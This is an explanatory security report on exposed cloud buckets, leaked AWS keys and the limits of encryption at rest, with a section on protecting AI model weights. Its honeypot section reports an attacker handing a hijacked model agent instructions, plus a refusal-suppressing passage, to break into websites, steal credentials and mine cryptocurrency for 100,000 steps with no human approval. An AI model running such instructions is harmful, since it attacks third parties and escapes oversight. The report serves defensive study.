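*What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026) gives the most recent large figure, 19.6 billion files in 535,480 open buckets. Its publisher, Mysterium VPN, sells a privacy service. The company queried an index on 24 May instead of scanning for buckets itself. The index, which it does not name, covered five providers and was current as of 25 March. The company counted file names and types without opening any files.

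The 19.6 billion figure therefore counts all files whose names a stranger could see, including some that a stranger could not download. In the 2018 scan, about a fifth of the listable buckets had no readable files among those tested.

Zukas also counts 685,047 "credential and key files". This category includes certificates, which are often public by design, and settings files that may not contain a live password. El Yadmani and colleagues examined 4,106 distinct files of one type in this category, the .env file, where programs often keep their passwords, and found working secrets in 18. They tested only certain kinds of secret, so the true number was probably higher, but it would have to be far higher for the number of such files to be close to the number of usable credentials.

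Zukas says exposure is growing and new files appear faster than owners remove old ones. One snapshot can't establish that, and earlier counts are inconclusive. Cyble (2025), a security company with its own scanning tool, reported more than 200 billion exposed files a year earlier.

| Count | Date of data | Providers | Buckets strangers could list | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continella and colleagues | February to June 2018 | Amazon only | 34,145 | 5.3 billion |
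| Cable and colleagues | Published 2021 | 3 | About 173,000 | No total; up to 100,000 checked per bucket |
| El Yadmani and colleagues | January 2024 | 4 | 453,296 | No total; about 9 million downloaded |
| Cyble | May 2025 | 7 | Over 660,000 | Over 200 billion |
| Zukas | March 2026 | 5 | 535,480 | 19.6 billion |

The rise from 2018 to 2024 mostly reflects better searching and more providers. Between the last two rows, the number of files falls by 90%, but the number of buckets falls by only about a fifth. Owners probably did not remove 180 billion files in ten months. The bucket count is more reliable than the file count, because a few enormous buckets can hold most of the files and indexes differ in how many files they record from each bucket.

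GrayhatWarfare's index shrank from 647,673 buckets in July 2023 to 416,693 in September, then grew again. The drop occurred because some owners had closed their buckets and others had asked the site to remove them. That drop of more than a third in eleven weeks is larger than the difference between the 2024 and 2026 counts, so those two counts show no clear trend. They do support an estimate of several hundred thousand known open buckets at any one time.

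### Why safer defaults have not emptied the lists

S3 buckets were already private by default when Continella and colleagues scanned them in 2018, so a person or a program had changed the permissions on each of the 34,145 they found open. Amazon introduced its block on public access in November 2018 and made it the default for new buckets in April 2023. To make a new bucket public, its owner now has to remove the block as well as change the permissions.

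Early evidence conflicts on whether the 2018 feature reduced exposure. Security Magazine reported that one count of exposed S3 files fell from 16 million in October 2018 to fewer than 2,000 after the feature arrived. That count cannot cover all of S3, because Continella and colleagues had found 5.3 billion listable files a few months earlier. The 16 million were about 0.3% of the files already known to be exposed. Cable and colleagues found that the proportion of vulnerable S3 buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, then rose again by 2020.

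El Yadmani and colleagues judged that the 2023 default was probably insufficient, because so many buckets with private information were still open afterwards. They reported 375,451 open AWS buckets in July 2023 and 316,180 in January 2024. Zukas attributes more than two-thirds of the 2026 total to AWS, which would be over 357,000 buckets. The AWS total has not clearly fallen, but this is a poor test of the new default. The change did not cover older buckets, which could keep the total high for years even if hardly any new ones were opening. A proper test would need the open buckets' creation dates, which none of these studies reports.

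Owners also have legitimate reasons to remove the block, such as running a website or sharing a dataset. If a colleague later puts a private file in the same bucket, the block won't protect it, and the colleague may not know that the bucket is public.

An S3 user can also share a private file by creating a signed link, which lets anyone who has it download the file until the link expires. This works even when the bucket blocks public access, because S3 treats the download as a request by the user who signed the link. If someone forwards the link or posts it on a web page, strangers can download the file, and a scan that tests bucket names won't find the link.

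Companies can also expose data through copies, for example by exporting a well-protected database to a less protected bucket. Zukas counted 985,645 database files of one common type and 102,005 disk images, each of which can contain a whole computer's software, data and saved passwords. AWS customers can also make a *snapshot*, a stored copy of a server's disk, and share it with everyone through a setting separate from those on buckets. Amazon lists public snapshots for its other customers, who can therefore find them without guessing names.

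Snapshots and buckets that are public for only minutes or hours are especially hard to count. The four editions of GrayhatWarfare's index that El Yadmani and colleagues describe came out between 49 and 75 days apart. A scanner that checks a bucket once every 60 days has about a 1 in 1,440 chance of catching a one-hour opening and a 1 in 2 chance of catching one that lasts a month. Periodic scans therefore mostly record mistakes that nobody corrects. A short exposure can still do damage, since Cable and colleagues' decoy buckets had visitors within a day. An attacker who knows a target's bucket names can also check them every few minutes, which would be impractical for someone scanning the whole internet.

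### Leaked access keys

Scanners can also search for leaked keys. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports on AWS access keys found in public code, AI datasets, software packages and software build logs. The company makes TruffleHog, the tool the Qubole thief used to test stolen secrets, and it published the study to launch a related product. Its scanners found 64,024 different keys, all of which worked when first found. On 10 August 2026, the company retested the 10,616 keys for which it had complete credentials, and 88% still worked.

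This does not mean that 88% of leaked keys stay usable. If an owner cancels a key within an hour of publishing it by mistake, the key will probably stop working before a scanner reaches it, so it never enters the collection. The company also does not explain how the keys with complete credentials might differ from the rest. Neither limit changes the finding that more than 9,000 keys were both public and usable on the same day.

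Among the 2,903 keys that had permission to look up their own creation date, the median age was about five years. Only 25 were less than a month old. Truffle Security infers from this that almost none had leaked recently, but somebody could have posted a five-year-old key last week. Better evidence of neglect is that 86% of these keys had no newer key beside them, so their owners had apparently not started to replace them.

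One in six of the 64,024 keys was a *root key*, which belongs to the account itself and has full control over it. Truffle Security connected 817 of the working keys to businesses, and 768 of those gave full control of the company's AWS account. Nine accounts in the wider set had spent over $10,000, but the median account with visible spending had cost its owner three cents in July. Many of the accounts were therefore probably abandoned experiments, though even an idle account is useful for LLMjacking.

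### Keys in AI training data

The largest source of these keys was Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. It accounted for 8,482 keys, about 13% of the total, in 3,394 public datasets. It ranks first partly because Truffle Security searched it hardest. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes the company's attempt to scan every public dataset on the site, which found 221,303 working credentials of all kinds. Ayrey counts only 3,343 AWS keys that passed an identity check. Truffle Security does not explain why this is lower than 8,482, but the higher figure may include keys that their owners had since cancelled.

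Most of these keys leaked somewhere else first. A programmer publishes code with a key in it, somebody collects that code into a training dataset, and others filter the dataset and publish their own versions. Of the credentials Ayrey counted, 44% appeared in more than one dataset. Someone pasted one key, for the blockchain service Infura, into a conversation with ChatGPT. A public collection of chat logs included the conversation, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets.

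Every working cloud key that Ayrey could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. The key's owner may never have heard of the dataset and cannot delete every copy, but can still revoke the key.

In the same scan, Ayrey's team used the leaked keys to look up the names, sizes and settings of buckets, without listing or opening any files. Of the 3,343 AWS keys, 907 could list the account's buckets. In the largest accounts, 51.7 terabytes of data sat in buckets that blocked public access. A scan for open buckets would have counted these as private, but blocking public access does not stop a thief whose key has permission to read them.

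### What the provider does about a leaked key

Amazon told ITPro that it notifies customers whenever it learns of an exposed key (*Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed*, 2026). It may also attach a quarantine policy, which limits what the key can do without disrupting the customer's systems. Truffle Security found this policy on 929 of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to individual users. Of those 929 keys, 112 had a version of the policy that Amazon stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left them working for about three years or more after a warning.

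Amazon's quarantine policy for leaked keys still lets a thief take a long list of damaging actions, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*. Amazon could disable the keys outright, but that might stop a hospital's or a shop's software without notice, and the customer would blame Amazon for the outage.

Google took a stricter approach and planned to start disabling exposed Google Cloud keys by default in June 2024, according to El Yadmani and colleagues. Ayrey's later scan still found 8,557 working Google keys in public datasets. Some customers may have opted out, and Google may not have known that the other keys had leaked.

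## Decoy buckets and servers: who comes looking and what they take

Scans rarely show who uses an open bucket or a leaked key, because only the owner has the logs. Researchers get such logs by setting up a decoy bucket, server or key with no legitimate users, called a *honeypot*. Strangers often find these decoys within minutes or hours, though most do very little with them.

### Buckets with famous names

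In October 2020, Cable and colleagues created empty buckets with the same 35 names on Amazon's, Google's and Alibaba's clouds and found that strangers were searching for them. Researchers in San Diego and Los Angeles, who summarised their work for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, filled their buckets with data that visitors could take.

The researchers opened 112 S3 buckets in February 2022 and left them up for six months. The full paper behind the APNIC article lists nine files they put in every bucket, including fake clients' Social Security numbers, mailbox backups, a cryptocurrency wallet and a private key for logging in to a server. Anyone could read the files and add new ones.

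The buckets differed only in their names. Forty-eight names combined an organisation, such as Tesla, Stanford or the FBI, with a word such as "production" or "private". Others came from popular bucket-guessing tools or used ordinary words. Forty were random 16-character strings, which nobody could realistically guess, and the researchers leaked half of these on sites such as GitHub and Twitter.

| Type of name | Average number of internet addresses that visited each bucket |
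|---|---|
| Company | 195 |
| University | 134 |
| Government body | 100 |
| Harmless word, such as "pictures" | 75 |
| Sensitive word, such as "passport" | 44 |
| Cryptocurrency | 28 |
| Random string, leaked | 6 |
| Control | 1 |

The researchers concluded that visitors find buckets by guessing names, not by following links, and that companies attract the most attention. The second conclusion depends heavily on Tesla. In their bucket-by-bucket counts, which differ slightly from the averages above, Tesla's six buckets had about 314 visitors each, compared with 118 for Walmart's and Tinder's and 123 for the two universities'. The pilot therefore shows that a famous name can attract many visitors, but not that companies in general do.

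The rest of the name mattered too. "Teslaproduction" drew visitors from 467 addresses and "teslahidden" from only 8, presumably because few people include "hidden" in their lists of guesses. An unusual name keeps out most of these visitors, but it doesn't stop anyone who learns the name some other way.

The first visitor listed a bucket's files within 40 minutes, but the first successful download came on day 27. Most visitors checked only whether a bucket existed or what it contained. More than 700 of the 6,567 addresses tried to download something. The most popular file was the fake client list, with 160 downloads. Visitors also uploaded 206 files, most of them empty. A few contained malicious code, including a program that would have given an outsider control of a computer that ran it. Only two were warnings to the owner that the bucket was public.

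### Separating thieves from crawlers

A visitor who lists a bucket's files could be a criminal, a security researcher or a search engine for open buckets. To tell them apart, the researchers ran a second experiment in October 2022 that gave visitors a chance to do something an honest visitor would not.

The researchers named 120 buckets after 60 of the largest American companies, two for each, and left them up for a month. Each bucket held encrypted files of fake financial data and one readable document. According to the document, the bucket belonged to a contractor, and the key to the files was on the contractor's server. The document gave an email address, a username and most of a password, which the reader had to complete with a personal three-digit number. The server was also a decoy, and no password worked.

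The researchers changed the document's name and the password every hour. If one address listed the files at noon and another later asked for a name used only during that hour, the two probably belonged to the same visitor or to people sharing information. By this test, about 95% of visitors used a single address, and one used 45.

Visitors from 182 addresses downloaded the document, and eight visitors then made more than 3,000 attempts in total to log in to the server. Three tried all 1,000 possible numbers, and the other five tried at most eight passwords each. One of those five used addresses belonging to NetSPI, a company that tests other companies' defences, and went from listing the bucket to trying the login within three minutes. The researchers counted all eight as malicious because no good motive excuses using somebody else's password on an unknown server. But they acknowledged that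 NetSPI may have known the login would fail, so even a login attempt doesn't reliably identify a criminal.

The test also can't distinguish a thief who took the files but ignored the server from a curious researcher, so eight is probably too low a count of visitors with bad intentions. Only one visitor used the email address, reporting the open bucket, asking for a reward and sending three reminders.

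Half of the 60 companies had a *vulnerability disclosure programme*, a published procedure for outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for payment. Their buckets drew about 18 addresses each, compared with 11 for the other companies, and six of the eight visitors who tried to log in had got the password from these buckets. Rewards may attract people who hunt for flaws. The researchers also suggest that companies with valuable online systems may be more likely to set up such programmes, in which case the programmes may not be what attracts visitors.

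Technology companies' buckets drew the most visitors of any sector, about 28 addresses each. Healthcare came second with 16. Disclosure programmes don't explain this gap, because all the healthcare companies had one and some of the technology companies did not.

Amazon warned the researchers about only four of the 232 buckets in the two experiments. It sent at least some of those warnings because people had found the buckets and reported them. A customer who opens a bucket by mistake therefore can't count on the provider to warn them.

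### How soon somebody uses a leaked key

Decoy keys give a more precise measure of speed, because AWS records each use. For *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026), Codatus, a small security company, put one AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first use came after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight.

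Other tests covered more places. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) reports on a test by Clutch Security, and ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports on one by Cybenari. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which the security company Entro left working keys on GitHub, Pastebin (a text-sharing site) and Reddit. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) instead measured the time between a visitor reading a key on a decoy AI server and somebody using it.

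| Where the key was | Delay before first use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 127 seconds at the fastest | ThreatDown |
| GitHub, in a repository that had just become public | 6 minutes at the fastest | Codatus |
| GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit together | 9 minutes at the fastest, 17 on average | Cabra |
| npm, a site for JavaScript packages | Under 60 seconds at the fastest | ThreatDown |
| PyPI, a site for Python packages | 119 seconds at the fastest; several hours in the other test | ThreatDown; Help Net Security |
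| Pastebin | 50 minutes at the fastest | ThreatDown |
| Docker Hub, a site for packaged software | A few minutes; 6.9 days in the other test | Help Net Security; ThreatDown |
| An ordinary web server | 47 hours at the fastest | ThreatDown |
| A decoy AI server | About 30 to 105 seconds after a visitor read the key in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh | CyberDesserts |

The test results are consistent for GitHub, where strangers use keys within minutes, but they differ by days for Docker Hub, so the figures for individual sites are only rough guides. The fastest time also depends on how many keys the testers planted and who happened to be searching that week.

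The first use of a leaked key is not always an attack. When an author at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet threats, posted AWS keys to GitHub, almost all of the early attempts to use them came from one company. In the Codatus test, outsiders used the keys 139 times. One operation made 126 of those requests and only asked AWS whose key it was, which confirms that a key works. A scanner running TruffleHog made another eight. The remaining five came from a single computer that listed servers and databases in the account, and they were the only sign of someone looking for something to take.

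Entro's visitors went further, checking how much the account spent and which AI models it could use, then making hundreds of attempts to run the models. Cabra noticed that none of them began by asking AWS whose key it was, and suggests that attackers avoid this request because defenders watch for it. But nearly all of the Codatus traffic consisted of that request, so not all attackers avoid it.

CyberDesserts' study is small, covering five days in May 2026. It describes six independent operators, but three of its six fast cases had the same technical fingerprint and led to the same group of machines, so there may have been only four. Even so, in most of the cases one computer read the key and a different one used it, so software must have passed the key along within a minute or two. Some of those machines were still testing a key 17 hours after the decoy server had shut down.

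Defenders are slower than attackers. According to CyberDesserts, AWS typically delivers its activity log 5 to 15 minutes after a request, so an alert based on the log comes too late to stop the first use of a key. In the Codatus test, GitHub automatically reported the keys to AWS, but AWS took between four and a half and nine hours to restrict them. That would have been too slow for the victim Sysdig studied, which lost control of its account in eight minutes. Making the repository private again did not help much either, since 38 of the 139 uses came afterwards.

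### What visitors want from an AI server

In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI service with no password. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most visitors checked which models the service offered, tried stolen keys or looked for exposed configuration files.

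One visitor attempted a form of LLMjacking in which the hijacked model plans and runs an attack. The visitor took the decoy for a working model and sent it full instructions for an AI agent to find targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The instructions came with about 74 software tools and a long passage meant to stop the model from refusing.

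Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a similar case from March 2026. Someone sent a 140,000-character prompt to a server running Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computers that doesn't require a password by default. The prompt contained instructions for Strix, an AI tool for testing defences, which the sender aimed at another organisation's live website.

Large request counts exaggerate the interest in AI, because any server on the internet attracts automated probes. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy AI server that received more than 113,000 requests in a month, only 23% of which were aimed at finding or exploiting AI features. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed the server within three hours, and the first probes of its capabilities arrived an hour later.

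Most visitors to decoys are ordinary scripts. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* counted about 16.6 million interactions with its decoys but only 14 possible AI agents, three of them confirmed. Palisade identifies agents by checking whether a visitor follows instructions planted in the decoy and by timing its replies, so it would miss an agent that ignored the instructions.

Credentials are a common target. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks on decoys posing as LiteLLM and other AI software. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists credential theft and cryptocurrency mining among the attackers' aims. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) records attempts to make decoy Ollama servers reveal AWS credentials and server login keys. Some visitors tried to get credentials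 from the metadata service through SSRF, the method Thompson probably used against Capital One.

### The untested case: a bucket of weights

A bucket named after a well-known AI company would probably draw more visitors than the average decoy. In the 2022 experiment, buckets named after technology companies drew the most visitors. The two named after Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, had 44 visitors each, about three times the average. AI companies are much better known now. But these numbers measure how many people looked, and most visitors took nothing.

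No published study appears to have tested whether thieves would copy a decoy that seemed to hold model weights. *Let Them Steal* (2026) reviews earlier decoy defences in machine learning, but those it describes address imitating a model by querying it many times, not stealing stored files.

The nearest test is by Elzer and colleagues, whose four decoy servers received 290,887 requests over 84 days. A thief could steal a model using an Ollama command that uploads it from the server to an outside site. Visitors tried this command 24 times, but never named a model on the server. Fourteen of the requests gave outside web addresses, and the rest were apparently attempts to find other files. These results are weak evidence about how much demand there is for secret weights, because the decoys listed only models that anyone could download for free.

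A better test would use pairs of buckets with similar company names, one listing files that look like an unreleased model and the other listing ordinary business files. The fake model files would need realistic sizes, since S3 shows file sizes to anyone who can list a bucket, and a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Researchers could store that much meaningless data and refuse download requests, which would let them record who asked without paying to send the data. However, this wouldn't show whether a visitor would have the patience and storage to take all the files.

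Even that test would probably miss an intelligence service that wanted one lab's weights. Such a service could study the lab's staff and suppliers instead of guessing bucket names, and it would be suspicious of an unreleased model in a public bucket. The San Diego and Los Angeles researchers worried that even ordinary visitors would recognise the trap, so they put different fake data in each bucket in their second experiment. A lab can also plant decoy keys inside its own systems, where an intruder may try them, but public decoys can't measure how often that happens.

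## Why encryption at rest does not stop a thief with valid credentials

Capital One encrypted the data that Thompson copied, and Snowflake encrypted the records that its customers lost in 2024. In both cases the thieves received readable data, because the storage service decrypts data for every request it accepts. As far as the public record shows, they did not break a cipher or steal an encryption key.

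### How S3 encrypts and decrypts a file

S3 encrypts each file with a *data key* and then encrypts the data key with a second key, often called a master key. This is *envelope encryption*. The customer can have the master key held in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which runs on secure hardware. AWS describes what then happens when someone uploads a file:

1. S3 asks KMS for a new data key.
2. KMS generates one, encrypts a copy of it with the master key, and sends S3 both the plain and the encrypted version.
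3. S3 encrypts the file with the plain data key, then removes that key from memory.
4. S3 stores the encrypted data key alongside the encrypted file.

When someone with permission requests the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS. KMS decrypts the data key with the master key and returns it to S3, which decrypts the file and sends back the contents. The person never handles either key and may not know the file was encrypted.

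With encryption at rest, the cloud service decrypts a file for anyone who passes the permission check. A thief with a valid credential passes that check and receives the file already decrypted.

Since 5 January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new file by default, with keys that Amazon manages. This encryption had been optional since 2011, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default* repeated the company's original description of the process as "totally transparent". S3 decrypts these files for anyone whose request it accepts, including an anonymous visitor to a public bucket. The new default therefore couldn't reduce the exposure of open buckets, although SC Media's *AWS says it will now encrypt S3 buckets by default* reported that security analysts thought it might. Scanners were still finding hundreds of thousands of open buckets in 2024 and 2026.

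### What the thieves of 2019 and 2024 could read

In its announcement of the breach, Capital One (2019) wrote that it encrypted data as standard practice but that, in the "particular circumstances" of the incident, the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data". Any authorised read decrypts the data, although the bank's wording makes this sound unusual. Capital One didn't explain in the announcement who controlled the master key. The bank may have used a key that needed no separate permission, so that anyone who could read the bucket could read the files. Or it may have used a key with its own permissions and given the firewall's role the right to use it.

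Some of the data stayed protected because Capital One had *tokenised* its most sensitive fields, replacing each Social Security number or account number with a substitute value. Turning the substitutes back into real numbers required a different method and different keys from those that protected the files. The role Thompson used evidently could not do this, and the bank reported that over 99% of Social Security numbers were safe.

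About 140,000 Social Security numbers were exposed anyway. One reason, according to a letter to the bank published by Senator Warren's office (2019), is that some small businesses had entered a Social Security number where the form asked for an employer number. The bank presumably tokenised by field, so a number in the wrong field stayed as typed. Such mistakes are hard to find afterwards. In January 2021, a year and a half after discovering the breach, Capital One was still analysing the stolen files and found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in them. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*, this brought the number of affected customers to 198,419, which must include only those whose most sensitive details were stolen.

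Snowflake encrypts all customer data by default and regularly changes the keys. The encryption did not stop a thief who logged in with an employee's password, because Snowflake decrypted any table that employee could query.

Ticketmaster may have had some protection similar to Capital One's tokens. Ticketmaster's *Information About Data Security Incident* lists email addresses, phone numbers and "encrypted" credit card information among the contents of the stolen database. Snowflake had encrypted the whole database, so Ticketmaster was probably referring to an extra layer of encryption on the card details. That layer would have protected the card details only if the thieves could not reach the key.

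Snowflake also offers Tri-Secret Secure, which combines its own key with one that the customer controls. Snowflake's *Data Encryption with Customer-Managed Keys* claims that the company cannot decrypt the data without the customer's consent. But Snowflake treats a query from a valid login as coming from the customer, so the option would not have kept out a thief with a working password.

A customer who controls the encryption key can interrupt a theft by disabling the key, which halts every running query, including one that is copying data out. This also stops the customer's own work, and somebody has to notice the theft first.

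### Which attackers each design stops

Customers have four main choices about who holds the master key. They can leave it to the provider, which is the default. They can create their own key in the provider's key service and attach a *key policy*, a rule that says who may use it. They can hold the master key in their own system outside the cloud, and the provider's key service must contact that system for each decryption. Or they can encrypt files before uploading them, so the provider never receives readable data.

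From the third row on, the table covers only cases where the bucket's own rules let the attacker fetch the file. In the first two rows, the attacker bypasses those rules.

| Attacker | Provider-managed key | Customer-managed key with its own policy | Key held outside the cloud | Encryption before upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief of a disk | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Provider employee | Depends on the provider's internal controls | Depends on the provider's internal controls | Cannot decrypt stored files alone; might see data during an authorised read | Stopped |
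| Anonymous visitor to a public bucket | Reads the file | Stopped | Stopped | Gets an encrypted file |
| Holder of a read-only role with no right to the key | Reads the file | Stopped | Stopped | Gets an encrypted file |
| Holder of a role that may also use the key | Reads the file | Reads the file | Reads the file until the customer's key system refuses | Reads the file after decrypting it |
| Account administrator | Reads the file | Usually reads it, after changing the permissions | Usually reads it, but cannot copy the master key | Gets an encrypted file, unless the account also controls the key |

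A customer-managed key stops anonymous visitors from reading files because AWS requires a signed request for any file encrypted through KMS. A customer who makes such a bucket public by mistake therefore exposes at most the file names. This is an advantage over the default encryption, and it would have protected many of the buckets that scanners find.

No design fully protects against an administrator, who can usually change the access rules. The Hacker News reported that UNC6426, a group that entered a company's AWS account through a developer's stolen GitHub token, decrypted the company's application keys once it had administrator rights.

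The two designs on the right take more work to run. A customer who holds the key outside the cloud has to keep it available, because nobody can read the files without it. Encryption before upload protects against the most attackers. According to AWS's *Updates to the Amazon S3 Encryption Client*, a customer who manages the keys alone is the only one who can read the data, even if every other access control fails. But the cloud provider's tools can't search or process the encrypted files, and the customer still has to protect the key. Some customers keep that key in KMS, in the same account as the files, where an administrator can probably access both.

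### Two roles and one key

Suppose an AI developer keeps its checkpoints in a bucket and encrypts them with its own key in KMS. Two programs use the bucket. The first totals each team's storage and needs only file names and sizes, but somebody carelessly gave its role permission to read everything. The second loads a checkpoint to resume training after a crash. Both roles may read the bucket, but only the second may use the key.

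A thief steals the first role's credentials and requests a checkpoint. The role is allowed to read the file, so S3 calls KMS to decrypt the data key. KMS has its own rules, which don't give this role permission, so it rejects the call and S3 returns an error. The thief learns the names and sizes of the checkpoints but not their contents.

If the thief steals the second role's credentials instead, both checks succeed and S3 sends the checkpoint in readable form.

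KodeKloud's *Demo S3 Encryption*, a set of training notes, shows the same result in a real account. An administrator with both permissions could download a test image, while a user with only the storage permission was denied access. That user could still list the files and change their descriptive labels, so the key kept the contents secret but did not protect the bucket from tampering.

A key policy therefore stops a thief with a stolen credential when the customer has granted permission to read the data separately from permission to use the key, and the credential carries only one of them. It is a second safeguard against the most common mistake in earlier cases, a role that can read more than it needs. If Capital One's firewall role had been able to read the bank's buckets but not use the key, Thompson would have obtained only file names.

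In practice, permission to read a file and permission to use its key tend to go together. An engineer whose program can't open a file will look up the error and add the missing key permission. If the engineer grants it to every role in the account to save time, every role will pass the second check. Customers can also undo the separation by using one key for everything. A role that can decrypt the company's logs can then decrypt its checkpoints too, if it can read the bucket that stores them.

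According to AWS, a program that uploads a large file in parts needs permission to decrypt with the key as well as to encrypt. Even a program that only saves checkpoints this way must therefore be allowed to decrypt, so protection has to come from the storage permissions. If the program's role can write to the bucket but not read from it, a thief with its credentials still can't read the checkpoints.

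### What encryption at rest does well

Encryption at rest almost completely solves the problem of lost or stolen disks. A provider has huge numbers of disks, and some will fail, be sent for repair or end up with a recycler. Anyone who obtains one without the keys can't read the data on it. None of the cloud thefts described so far involved a stolen disk, perhaps partly because encryption makes stealing one pointless.

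Encryption at rest also makes deletion easier. A customer who wants to delete a dataset may have copies in backups and other regions and can't be sure of finding them all. If every copy depends on one master key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable. It doesn't affect copies that a thief has already downloaded, because S3 decrypted those before sending them.

Encrypting files with a key in KMS also creates a second record of access, which matters most to a customer who has not turned on logging of file reads. AWS's activity log records requests to KMS, and by default these entries include the name of the file that S3 was decrypting. A victim might be able to reconstruct much of the theft from them.

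*Bucket keys*, a popular way to save money on AWS, weaken this log. They let S3 create data keys for a whole bucket from one intermediate key, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%. But S3 then contacts KMS far less often, and the log identifies only the bucket, not the file. That is reasonable for old holiday photos, but a bucket of model weights contains a few very large files that programs seldom load, so bucket keys save little money there and remove useful evidence.

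### When the thief encrypts the files

A thief who can write to a bucket can also use the provider's encryption against the owner. *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025), from Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, described two victims of a group Halcyon calls Codefinger. The group had obtained AWS keys with permission to read and write the victims' files.

Codefinger used SSE-C, an S3 feature in which the customer supplies an encryption key with each request. S3 discards the key after using it, so the customer has to supply it again to read the file. Codefinger replaced the victims' files with versions encrypted under a key that only the group had. The activity log kept a fingerprint of the key, which is enough to recognise the key but not to reconstruct it. The group then set the files to be deleted within seven days and left a note demanding payment in bitcoin.

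The files were probably encrypted already, but this did not stop the attacker, because S3 decrypted them for a valid credential and encrypted them again as instructed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* advises potential victims to enforce encryption for all stored data. That is reasonable general advice, but only the agency's other suggestion, restricting the use of SSE-C, would have stopped this attack.

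Without the attacker's key, the encrypted copy is permanently lost, as Halcyon said, but the owner may have another copy. S3 can keep earlier versions of a file when someone overwrites it. AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* recommends turning this on and backing up important data, perhaps to a different account. A separate account helps because an intruder with enough permissions could delete the earlier versions too.

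AWS also reported that its automatic defences blocked a high percentage of these attempts, but it did not give the number. It acknowledged that it has difficulty telling legitimate from malicious use when the credentials are valid. It traced the attacks, and a large portion of security events in general, to stolen long-term access keys.

In April 2026, fifteen months after Halcyon's report, AWS began turning SSE-C off by default. The change covers all new buckets, and existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. Accounts that already used SSE-C keep it on their existing buckets, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026). AWS's *Advanced notice* gave simplicity as the reason. It said that SSE-C had offered no practical security benefit since KMS launched in November 2014, and that few applications still needed it. If so, Amazon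 left a little-used feature with serious potential for abuse switched on for more than eleven years.

The new default would stop a thief whose credentials can only read and write files from using SSE-C, but a thief whose credentials also allow changes to a bucket's encryption settings can switch it back on.

Attackers can also hold files hostage by exploiting customer-managed keys. Tenable's 2021 study *The Urgent Threat of Ransomware to S3 Buckets Due to Misconfigurations* lists two ways to do this. An attacker can copy the data and then destroy the key, or change the key's policy so that the owner can no longer use it. A customer-managed key therefore adds a single point of failure for the whole bucket. AWS makes customers schedule a key's deletion in advance, which gives an alert owner time to cancel it. Tenable, which sells tools for finding excessive permissions, found that every environment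 it sampled had at least one identity that could have carried out some form of ransom attack on 90% or more of an account's buckets.

### Why some identity can always decrypt the weights

Tokens protected most of Capital One's Social Security numbers because most of the bank's programs did not need the real numbers. A program can match two records by their tokens as easily as by the numbers themselves. Ordinary methods can't replace model weights with tokens, because a server needs the actual values to calculate an answer and a training program needs them to update the weights at every step.

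Every server that runs the model must obtain the weights in readable form, so some identity must have permission to decrypt them. This is true wherever the lab keeps the key. If the lab holds the key outside the cloud, the server needs permission to use it to decrypt the weights. If the lab encrypts the weights before upload, the server needs a credential to fetch the key. A thief who steals that server's credentials can usually do whatever the server can, including decrypting the weights.

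The lab can still reduce the number of identities that have permission to decrypt the weights. Using a separate key for the final weights would prevent programs that handle logs, training data and billing from decrypting them, even if those programs have overly broad storage permissions. Servers that answer users need to read the weights but not write them, so the lab can withhold write permission to keep a thief with the servers' credentials from overwriting the files and demanding a ransom.

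Disabling the key in an emergency would also disrupt a lab less than it would a Snowflake customer. A server that has already loaded the weights keeps them in memory and doesn't need the key again until it restarts. If the lab disabled the key during a suspected theft, running servers could keep answering users, although no new ones could start. The thief could not decrypt any more files, but would keep whatever they had already copied.

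### Releasing the key only to verified machines

In every design so far, the key service decides by looking at the credential. It could also check the machine. *Confidential computing* makes this possible by running a program in a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the provider's own management software. Nvidia has built a version of this into its data-centre GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, since the H100. A lab could use it like this:

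1. The lab encrypts the weights before uploading them and stores the key in a key service.
2. A server starts the lab's software in the isolated area. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs a report containing it, using a secret built into the chip. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
3. The key service checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list the lab has approved.
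4. If they match, the service sends the key in a form that only the isolated area can open.
5. The server downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside that area.

The first step is essential because if S3 did the decrypting, it would send readable weights to anyone with the right credential, and the check on the machine would come too late.

Thompson used the firewall role's credentials from outside Capital One's network, and the Qubole thief used customers' roles from a rented server. With this design, a thief who did the same to this lab could download the encrypted weights but could not get the key, because the thief's computer could not produce a valid report. The design also protects against a provider's employee who can inspect a server's memory, which ordinary encryption at rest does not do.

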